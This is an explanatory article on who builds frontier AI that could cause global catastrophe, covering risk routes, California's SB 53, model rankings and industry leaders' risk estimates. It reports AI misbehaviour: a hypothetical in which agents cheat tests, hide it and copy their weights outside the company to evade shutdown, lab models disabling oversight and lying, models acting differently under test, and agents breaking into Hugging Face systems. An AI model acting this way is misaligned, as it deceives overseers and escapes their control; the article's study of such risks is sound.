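# Who Is Building AI That Could End the World?

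## What does it mean to say that someone is building AI that could end the world?

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and several of the people who run them have said publicly that such systems could one day kill most or all of humanity. The popular shorthand for that danger, "world-ending AI," covers scenarios in which people use AI as a weapon or lose control of it, and it nearly always refers to systems that do not exist yet. No developer is trying to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows of an existing system that could end the world.

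The worry is much older than the companies building AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it in the early days of computing. The report is the fullest public account of how AI systems work and how they might fail. It is an assessment by more than 100 experts, and over 30 countries and international bodies nominated the members of its advisory panel.

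### How developers make a frontier model

A model is the trained core of an AI system. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how an input (such as a question) becomes an output (such as an answer). In the first stage of training, called pre-training, engineers gather text, images and other data and run the model through billions or trillions of examples, while an algorithm, rather than an engineer, adjusts the weights after each mistake. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

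The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not yet very useful as a product. In post-training, developers reward outputs they want and penalise outputs they don't, using human judgements for some tasks and automatic checks for others, such as whether code runs. They alternate this with testing until the model meets their specifications. Then they connect it to other software. An agent is a model that can browse the web, run code, keep notes and work through a long task with little supervision.

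Because a model's behaviour comes from training rather than being written out line by line, developers cannot fully predict what a finished model will do, and often cannot explain why it did something.

Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. By the end of 2025, developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

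A developer can sell access to a finished model over the internet and keep the weights to itself. It can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and the developer can never recall it. Or the developer can use the model internally for its own research, where outsiders can see the least. Most large developers now have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Some also admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to an employee's.

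A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be unremarkable today. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains such models. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work, which is a fixed and much higher standard.

Recursive self-improvement is one way developers might get from the frontier to superintelligence. In the broad sense, it means that AI does a growing share of the work of building more capable AI. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's AI law, reserves the term for the point at which AI fully automates AI research, and notes that this might cause an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of models builds a better one faster than the last. Full automation has not happened, but self-improvement in the broad sense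 is a matter of degree, so people who argue about whether it has "started" are often just using different definitions. "Pacing" refers to proposals to slow gains in capability, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up.

### Three routes to catastrophe

**Misuse** is harm caused by people who use an AI system as a tool. For example, a small group might want to release an engineered virus. Its members have read the scientific papers, but papers leave out much of the practical know-how needed to make an experiment work, and their early attempts fail. They describe each failure to an AI model and get back a likely explanation.

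Parts of this scenario are already real. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. They also cite the first whole virus genome designed by an AI model trained on biological data, though that virus infects bacteria. The evidence on real-world help is more mixed. One study found that a model without safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone on harmless stand-ins for weapons work, while earlier and smaller studies found little or no effect. An attacker would also need to obtain materials, and nobody has measured well how much of an obstacle that remains. Killing everyone would take far more than causing a pandemic that killed millions, and none of these experiments provides evidence about whether AI could help someone do that.

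**Loss of control** starts from misalignment, which means a system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe a small experiment that shows how this can happen. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead of collecting it. The agent had learned a rule that produced the intended behavior only while the coin stayed in place.

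Suppose a company sets thousands of copies of a far more capable agent to design its successor. Training has rewarded these agents for passing tests, and some have learned to cheat and hide it, because they lost the reward when staff caught them. They have acquired an aim that oversight obstructs, so they copy their weights to machines outside the company. By the time staff notice, shutting down the company's servers no longer stops the agents. In the extreme version, the agents come to treat people as an obstacle and have the means to act on that.

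Official sources differ on how bad things must get before the term "loss of control" applies. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed to assess AI. By the brief's definition, people have lost control once they can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or shut down a system that acts on its own. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which regaining control must be impossible or extremely costly. A short episode that engineers end could meet the panel's definition but not the stricter one. The stricter sense is the one that matters for the end of the world, so "loss of control" here means that people can no longer correct or shut down a misaligned system.

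Both groups agree on three necessary conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that gives the system an opening, such as access to cloud computers or permission to run code. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues report that in laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and chaired the safety report, said that all three conditions were met outside the laboratory in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

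**Seizure of power** does not require AI to malfunction. Every ruler so far has depended on soldiers, officials, engineers and other people who could refuse an order. A head of government or of a company could instead command AI systems that do most of that work, including breaking into rivals' networks, monitoring opponents and running the administration. If the systems did exactly what they were told, a refusal by human staff would no longer matter very much. This route has been studied less than the other two. The UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 touched on it, warning that concentrated AI capability "could enable authoritarian capture", as quoted in eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. The likely result is permanent tyranny. Mass death is possible and extinction is a remote possibility, so this route counts as the "end of the world" only in a loose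 sense.

Recursive self-improvement, which some accounts list as a further route, is better thought of as something that would make each of these worse. It would give people less time to notice a problem, and whoever reached it first might pull far ahead of everyone else.

### Three claims in one phrase

Saying that a company is building AI that could end the world may mean that today's models could end it, that the systems the company hopes to build could, or that those systems probably will. People often switch between these claims, but each needs different evidence.

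Showing that today's models could end the world would take a demonstration, or something close to one. To show that people could lose control of a model, testers would need to see a single system plan over long periods, hide from its monitors, obtain its own computers and keep running while people tried to stop it, all in realistic conditions. To show that misuse could be catastrophic, they would need to see novices with a model complete the hard steps of weapons work that novices without one cannot. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems showed early signs of the capabilities needed for loss of control, but not at the necessary level.

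That conclusion is now dated because it rests on evidence from before December 2025, when agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. By July 2026 the UN panel expected agents to soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks, according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026). Singer and colleagues note that models have since found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. Clean test results are also less reassuring than they used to be, because models increasingly detect tests and may behave differently during them. Even so, nobody has shown a system that can do the whole chain, and even the most pessimistic writers don't believe that one exists. In an online supplement, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose book argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, answer the question *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT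 could kill us all?* with "No. The worry is about forthcoming advances in AI."

The claim about **the systems companies aim to build** is that they would go far beyond chatbots and could cause a catastrophe. The companies say themselves that they are aiming far beyond chatbots. Soares and Yudkowsky collect their statements, including one from OpenAI that it was beginning to turn its aim to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". It is harder to establish that such a system could cause a catastrophe, because nobody can test a machine that does not exist. The evidence has to come from trends in the relevant capabilities, experiments on weaker models, and arguments about what a more capable version would do.

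Some experts think AI will never acquire the abilities it would need to end the world. Others think it may, but that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The speed of recent progress counts against the first view. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of software tasks agents could complete had doubled about every seven months. The second view is challenged by early findings that more capable models are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback that trains them. The best support for the optimists would be a safeguard that keeps working against a model able to understand it and plan around it. The UN panel leaves open whether today's safeguards would do so. This is far from proof that AI will end the world, but it is enough to make it reasonable to say that AI could, and in that sense the charge against the companies deserves a serious hearing.

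The claim that such systems **probably will** end the world needs much more support than the claim that they could. Somebody must build the system, it must be misaligned or fall to people who would misuse it, and the safeguards must then fail. The overall probability is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. If each step has a probability of one half, the total is one in eight; if each has a probability of nine tenths, it is almost three in four. Disagreements about the steps that look reasonable therefore lead to large disagreements about the result, and there is no record of past cases to settle them.

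People in the field call their personal estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out that some mean extinction by "doom" while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, so two people who quote the same figure may not agree. The UN panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* gives no probability for severe loss of control. Someone can think a catastrophe is unlikely and still object to anyone running the risk.

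### Where the law draws the line

Legislators have had to define some of these terms with numbers. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) was the first US law on frontier AI safety and took effect on 1 January 2026, after the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

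The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. At full speed, one such chip would take about 3,000 years to reach the threshold, and 100,000 of them would take a little under twelve days. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have heavier duties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies.

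Compute is a convenient metric because developers know before training starts roughly how much they will use, but it is a poor measure of danger. A model just under the threshold may be as capable as one just over it, and the legislators wrote that smaller companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk in the future.

"Catastrophic risk" in SB 53 means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done at least one of these things:

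- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

SB 53's threshold for a "catastrophic risk" is far below the end of the world. Serious injuries to more than 50 people would meet it, and so would more than $1 billion in damage. A single strong hurricane can do far more damage than that. The low threshold makes sense for a law meant to catch trouble early, but it means that a company can report a "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 without suggesting that anything like extinction is possible.

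The definition covers weapons misuse and loss of control, but it covers a seizure of power only if that involves one of the listed acts. The statute also expressly excludes lawful activity of the federal government. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise on whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but this requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

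## Which companies are building the most capable systems, and who runs them?

Brookings estimated that California's law covers five to eight companies, which is about the number of leading developers. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest released models in the world. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, and Meta were close behind in late summer but have since fallen further behind. Several Chinese developers rank next, followed by Amazon, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. Safe Superintelligence, a secretive start-up, is hard to rank.

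### How the models rank

The scores below come from the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, rebuilt in October. The index combines nine tests in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Many of the tasks are fairly realistic. In one coding test, an agent changes a real software project and is graded on whether the project's maintainer would accept the change. In one science test, it carries out a research task at a computer terminal and must pass every check to get any credit. About 60% of the index comes from tests with private questions or answers, so developers can't easily train a model on them.

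Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first of 74 models, with a score of 65. OpenAI took second place in mid-November with GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 62, five points more than its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google then released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, which came third with 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

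In the table, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do whatever a human mind can. This is a lower standard than superintelligence.

| Developer | Led by | Strongest released model | Index score, Oct–Nov 2026 | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | "Powerful AI" |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | Superintelligence |
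| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | AGI |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | Grok 4.7 | 50 at most | Understanding the universe |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | AGI |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Muse Wonder | 44 | "Personal superintelligence" |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 | AGI |
| Z.ai | Zhang Peng | GLM-5.3 | 32 | AGI |
| Alibaba | Eddie Wu | Qwen3.8 | 40 on an older version | Superintelligence |

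Grok's figure is an upper limit. In late October, a month after Grok 4.7 came out, Anthropic and OpenAI models held the top five places, and a Google model was sixth with 50.

A lead of a point or two in these rankings means very little. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but reports that it is bad at software engineering. Fable 5.2 and Astra take the top two places on a separate index from the research group Epoch AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch also gave six models, including those two, some of its own staff's work, and that none met its standard for an employee. So three rankings place a model from Anthropic or OpenAI first among public models, though even the best is still some way from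 replacing Epoch's staff.

Bigger gaps also depend on the choice of test. When Artificial Analysis moved to the current version of its index, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Scores depend on spending too. Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's second-best model on the index, scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, where it works on each problem for longer and costs ten times as much.

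The order also changes quickly. On 4 September 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Meta, SpaceX, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. Ten weeks later Google had risen from seventh to third.

### The three at the front

**Anthropic** released Fable 5.2 and a sibling model, Mythos 5.2, in November. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks most people doing everyday things won't notice much difference from Opus 5.5, and recommends Fable 5.2 for long, complex or difficult work. It cost $26.54 per task on the index, compared with $6.44 for Gemini 4 Neon.

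Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, generally avoids the word "superintelligence". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* instead describes "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at many times human speed. In practice, that is hard to distinguish from superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were "explicitly aiming to build superintelligence", according to a list of quotations kept by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building it. The word "explicitly" is an exaggeration for Anthropic, but the rest of the claim is fair.

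Amodei decides Anthropic's position on major public questions, including how governments may use its models. In February 2026 he refused a Pentagon demand to drop the company's restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder, is chief science officer. Jan Leike leads research on preventing misalignment, as he previously did at OpenAI. Chris Olah, another co-founder, started the company's research into what happens inside a model.

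**OpenAI** is the most direct about its goal. "Before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company," Altman wrote in June 2025. That October, he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a target of building a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Using such a system to improve AI would be recursive self-improvement in the narrow sense.

OpenAI also has a huge consumer business. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to The Economist's *Could AI’s leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* In 2025 Altman hired Fidji Simo to run the consumer side and kept research, compute and safety under his direct control. The two sides compete for staff and chips, and Altman decides who gets them. In December 2025, for example, he declared a "code red" and moved people from other projects to improving ChatGPT.

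Altman's other main job is raising money. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), a set of portraits based on a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, describes him as a gifted salesman with total faith that more compute will keep producing better models. It also reports that many former colleagues complain that he tells different people different things. Besides Pachocki, the senior technical people are Mark Chen, whom OpenAI made chief research officer in 2025, and Greg Brockman, the co-founder and president.

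**Google DeepMind** is Google's AI research arm. Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He talks about AGI far more than about superintelligence, and by AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of a person. Shane Legg, another co-founder, is Chief AGI Scientist. In January 2025 he still put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%.

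Nothing in DeepMind's public plans suggests that it would stop at AGI instead of going on to superintelligence. Superintelligence is the top level of a scale of AI ability that Legg and several colleagues published in 2023.

Hassabis has less freedom than the other four leaders. He directs research and model development, but Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, outranks him, and Google decides how much money and compute his division gets and which products use its models. According to VandeHei, Hassabis had expected scientists and world leaders to govern the lab that developed advanced AI, and the public to see the results only after it had solved big problems. He now runs a division that releases a model every couple of weeks. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the technology chief, has much of the responsibility for these releases and announced the latest one under his own name in *Introducing Gemini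 4 Neon* (2026).

### SpaceX and Meta

Musk founded xAI in 2023. It bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX now owns the rockets, the Starlink satellites, the social network and the Grok models, and Musk runs all of it. The AI business uses the name SpaceXAI, including in *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026).

Musk's SpaceX briefly drew level with OpenAI in August, when Grok 4.6 scored 61, two points behind the leader, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). That score is not comparable with Gemini 4 Neon's 61 in November, because the tests had become much harder by then. Claude Fable 5 scored 62 on the August version but only 50 on the version introduced in September. SpaceX released Grok 4.7 on 21 September, according to Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing,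 safety upgrades* (2026), but it did not keep up with the autumn releases from the other three companies.

Its successor is late. Musk blamed part of the delay on a decision to rewrite the software used to train and run the model, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). Musk himself tends to announce news about Grok, from the size of a model to its release schedule, and no chief scientist has a comparable public role. By February 2026, about half of xAI's twelve founders had left.

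xAI's official mission is to understand the universe. Musk has also predicted that by 2030 AI "will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined". This is a forecast about AI in general, but Musk is spending heavily to be among those who make it come true.

Meta uses the word "superintelligence" more prominently than anyone else. Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025 and wrote that the company wanted to "bring personal superintelligence to everyone", meaning an assistant that helps each person pursue their own goals. That sounds gentler than a machine that automates all research, but a system capable enough to be called superintelligent could presumably do both.

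Zuckerberg made the founding decisions personally. Meta paid about $14 billion for nearly half of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Zuckerberg also recruited researchers himself, offering some of the highest pay the industry had seen. One recruit, Shengjia Zhao, came from OpenAI and became the labs' chief scientist.

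Meta's results have been mixed. In September 2026 it said that it had caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI (Wheatley, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). This was optimistic but not absurd, since its Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 that month against 53 for the two leaders. The newer Muse Wonder scores 44 on the current, harder index (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026), 21 points behind Fable 5.2. Meta does better on price. Muse Ember, a small model, scores 36 at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task.

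The five leaders differ greatly in how secure their power is. The Economist ranked them against the tycoons behind earlier American technologies by company size, personal wealth and control over the business. Musk came eighth and Zuckerberg eleventh, mostly because of cars, rockets and social media. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all ranked in the bottom half. Altman answers to a board that once briefly removed him, and Amodei owns only a small stake in Anthropic. But a ranking based on payrolls and profits may be a poor measure of what a person could do with a very capable AI system, and The Economist notes that the technology is in its infancy.

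### The next tier

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that Yang Zhilin co-founded in 2023, has the strongest Chinese model. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis index in October and beat every other model on one test of work at a computer terminal. In July, Kimi K3 scored only three points below Claude Fable 5 on an easier version of the index. Yang says his goal is to build AGI.

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, runs both. The company describes its purpose as unravelling "the mystery of AGI with curiosity". Z.ai, which came out of Tsinghua University, is also pursuing AGI. Both companies' models score in the low thirties, below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

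Alibaba uses the most ambitious language of the four. Eddie Wu, its chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Alibaba's large Qwen3.8 model scored 40 on the September 2026 index, while the leaders scored 53. Unlike the start-ups, Alibaba has a large cloud business to pay for more attempts. Other big Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance and Tencent, also train models.

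**Microsoft** depends heavily on OpenAI, in which it owns a large stake, but it has its own superintelligence team. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg, has led Microsoft's AI division since 2024 and launched the team in November 2025. Suleyman calls the goal "humanist superintelligence" and says people must remain "unequivocally in control". He also wants to rule out systems that can "endlessly improve and adopt their own purposes". Taken literally, this would exclude the kind of automated research that OpenAI is aiming for. Microsoft's own models have not ranked near the top of the index.

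**Amazon** is a major investor in Anthropic and builds its own models. In December 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, put Peter DeSantis, a long-serving cloud executive, in charge of the models and the company's chips. Amazon has used "AGI" in the name of its research group but mostly promotes its models as practical tools for cloud customers.

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of **Mistral**, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that he did not believe in AGI and compared talk about it to talk about creating God. Mistral sells models to businesses and governments, particularly European ones that would rather not depend on American suppliers.

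**Safe Superintelligence** has no public model to test, so outsiders can't tell whether it is ahead of Mistral or behind it. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the company in 2024 and became its chief executive a year later. It announced that it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and that it would sell nothing until it had built one. Sutskever has since said that he might release something earlier, partly so that the public can see what powerful AI is like.

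New companies keep joining the lower ranks. In November, Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded, released a small open-weight model that scored 20.

### The models that nobody outside can rank

The scores above are all for models that outsiders could test. The leading companies have stronger models they have not released, so public rankings lag behind what these companies have built.

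Delay explains part of this. After pre-training a model, a company still has to finish post-training, run safety tests and find enough chips to serve customers. On 27 October 2026 the best score on the index was 58, for Claude Opus 5.5. By mid-November Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, which scored 65. Developers take months to build a model like that, so Anthropic very probably had some version of it running when the October ranking came out. Anyone who relied on that ranking would have underestimated the company by about seven points, more than the current gap between first and third place.

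Grok 4.8 gives outsiders a rare view of how a model is developed, because Musk talks about it so much. In September, Musk described it as a model with 2.5 trillion parameters (Schock, 2026, *Grok 4.8*). In November, Musk said that it had finished pre-training and was in reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that works through rewards. SpaceX had still not released it in early December. Asked how Grok 4.8 compared with Opus 5.5, Musk answered "Not as good", so an unreleased model does not always change the ranking of companies.

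Companies may also hold a model back because it is too expensive to offer widely, more useful for their own research, or dangerous. The Economist mentions an Anthropic model so good at hacking that it caused panic among policymakers.

A company can have a stronger version of a model than the one it releases. Artificial Analysis tests Fable with its "default fallback", which sends some requests to another model. When Artificial Analysis tested the original Fable 5 in June 2026, 2% of the tasks in one test went to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic said the fallback was used in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The effect on the overall score is probably small, but it could be larger for sensitive subjects if those requests trigger the fallback. Staff could also let a model work for longer than any setting sold to customers allows, and the effort scores for Opus 5.5 suggest that this might help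 quite a lot.

All of this applies to companies further down the list too, but it matters less there. Meta would still be behind even if it had an unreleased model ten points better than Muse Wonder. But a better unreleased model at Anthropic or OpenAI would be the real frontier, and any dangerous new ability would probably appear in it first, when only the company's staff and perhaps a few invited evaluators could see it.

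### Who aims at superintelligence from near the front

If "near the frontier" means having a released model within five points of the best one, OpenAI passes both halves of the test by its own account. Anthropic also passes if Amodei's description of "powerful AI" matters more than the term he uses. Google DeepMind is certainly near the frontier. Its stated aim is AGI, so on a strict reading it passes only the first half, but its own researchers treat superintelligence as the next level above AGI, and it is reasonable to count it as the third company.

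Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba and Safe Superintelligence all say they want superintelligence but have not shown that they are near the frontier. SpaceX belongs with them in practice, given what Musk expects AI to become, although xAI's mission statement does not mention superintelligence. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai aim to build AGI but are further behind. Amazon and Mistral do not say they want superintelligence and have not shown that they are near the frontier.

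The second group could change within months. Between July and September 2026, Moonshot, SpaceX and Meta each had a model that scored within five points of a leading model on the index used at the time.

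## What do the builders say about the danger, and should they be believed?

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who head the three leading companies, have all signed a warning that AI could wipe out humanity (Pillay, 2025, *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*). The one-sentence statement, from May 2023, called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, organised it. Hundreds of researchers also signed, but Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg did not. The statement contains no probability, date or policy, so people with very different views could agree to it.

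### The leaders' own words

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In January 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". His tone was milder in June 2025, when he wrote that the takeoff towards superintelligence had begun and was less weird than one might expect. Four months later an interviewer asked whether he still considered superintelligence the greatest threat to mankind's existence, and he answered "Yes." He gave no probability on any of these occasions.

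In October 2023 Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. In September 2025 he said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Neither phrase necessarily means extinction, since a permanent dictatorship would presumably count too.

In February 2025 Musk spoke of "only 20% chance of annihilation". The next month Senator Ted Cruz asked him how likely it was that killer robots would annihilate humanity, and Musk said "20% likely, maybe 10%", within five to ten years.

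Hassabis has avoided numbers, but in February 2025 he called it "insane" to say there was nothing to worry about. His colleague Shane Legg was asked in 2011 how likely extinction was within a year of something like human-level AI. "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," he said. Google's Sundar Pichai said in June 2025 that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high" but that he was optimistic, because a high risk would unite humanity against it. His optimism depends on people believing the warnings in time.

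Most of these quotations come from ControlAI's campaign list, which reflects how the leaders have sounded at their most worried, so it is a poor guide to how they usually talk.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a pre-training researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent about three years in the industry, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes him as writing that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His central claim was that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him adding that executives soften their words for the press and express fear in private.

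Safety researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but far fewer people noticed. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the episode, reports that Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. The blogger attributes the difference to senior people who still worked at the companies saying Coxon was right.

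Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in a post, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" (quoted in TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*). He put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In its official response, Anthropic stressed the strength of its safeguards. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to Constantin (2026) in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*.

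The next day Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee. He previously ran alignment research at OpenAI and later headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) gives the most careful version of the argument that any of these insiders has published, and it has two steps.

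The first step is speed. Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion might produce more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made in nearly a decade, and that the result would be superintelligence. He says full automation could easily take from several months to several years. The second step is motive. Training by reward may give agents misaligned goals, and human control would get in the way of those goals. Christiano thinks recent incidents show that this is more than a theoretical possibility. If developers build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, in which case "most people could die".

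In a footnote he estimated the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over one year and 15% over three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable. He said he had joined because OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it rose to the occasion.

On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", a day after publishing an essay calling for slower development.

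Coxon's posts make claims about what his colleagues thought and about the danger itself. He is a much better witness to the first, because he was in a position to know it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, accepts him as a witness to his colleagues' views in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), but rejects the idea that extinction by 2030 is a realistic worry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called Coxon a low-level employee of four months. That is a bit unfair, since he had already spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI, but his job was training models, and he had no special expertise in predicting catastrophes.

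Even on the first claim, "the people building AI" is too broad. Hubinger and Marks speak for Anthropic, whose founders were worried about AI safety and which presumably attracts staff who share that worry. Their agreement is good evidence of what people at Anthropic think, but weaker evidence of what people at Meta or Microsoft think.

### Why the percentages can't be averaged

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* presents several of these figures alongside one from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI ever since. The figures are not all answers to the same question.

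| Who and when | Figure | Outcome | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, as cited in 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction | None given | None given |
| Amodei, October 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe for civilisation | None given | None given |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | None given |
| Musk, February 2025 | 20% | Annihilation | None given | None given |
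| Musk, March 2025 | 10–20% | Robots annihilate humanity | 5–10 years | None given |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None given |
| Christiano, September 2026 | 4%; 15% | Irreversible loss of control | 1 year; 3 years | "All things considered" |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | 1 year | Higher if developers race without precautions |

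Musk's 20%, Amodei's 25% and Christiano's 4% are estimates of different things, so their average, about 16%, isn't the probability of any event. Amodei's estimate includes disasters that most people would survive. Christiano's covers only one year. If the yearly risk stayed at 4% for a decade, the total would be about a third, so the lowest figure in the table could easily imply the greatest danger. But Christiano is estimating loss of control and says only that most people *could* die if it happened, so his figure for extinction would be lower.

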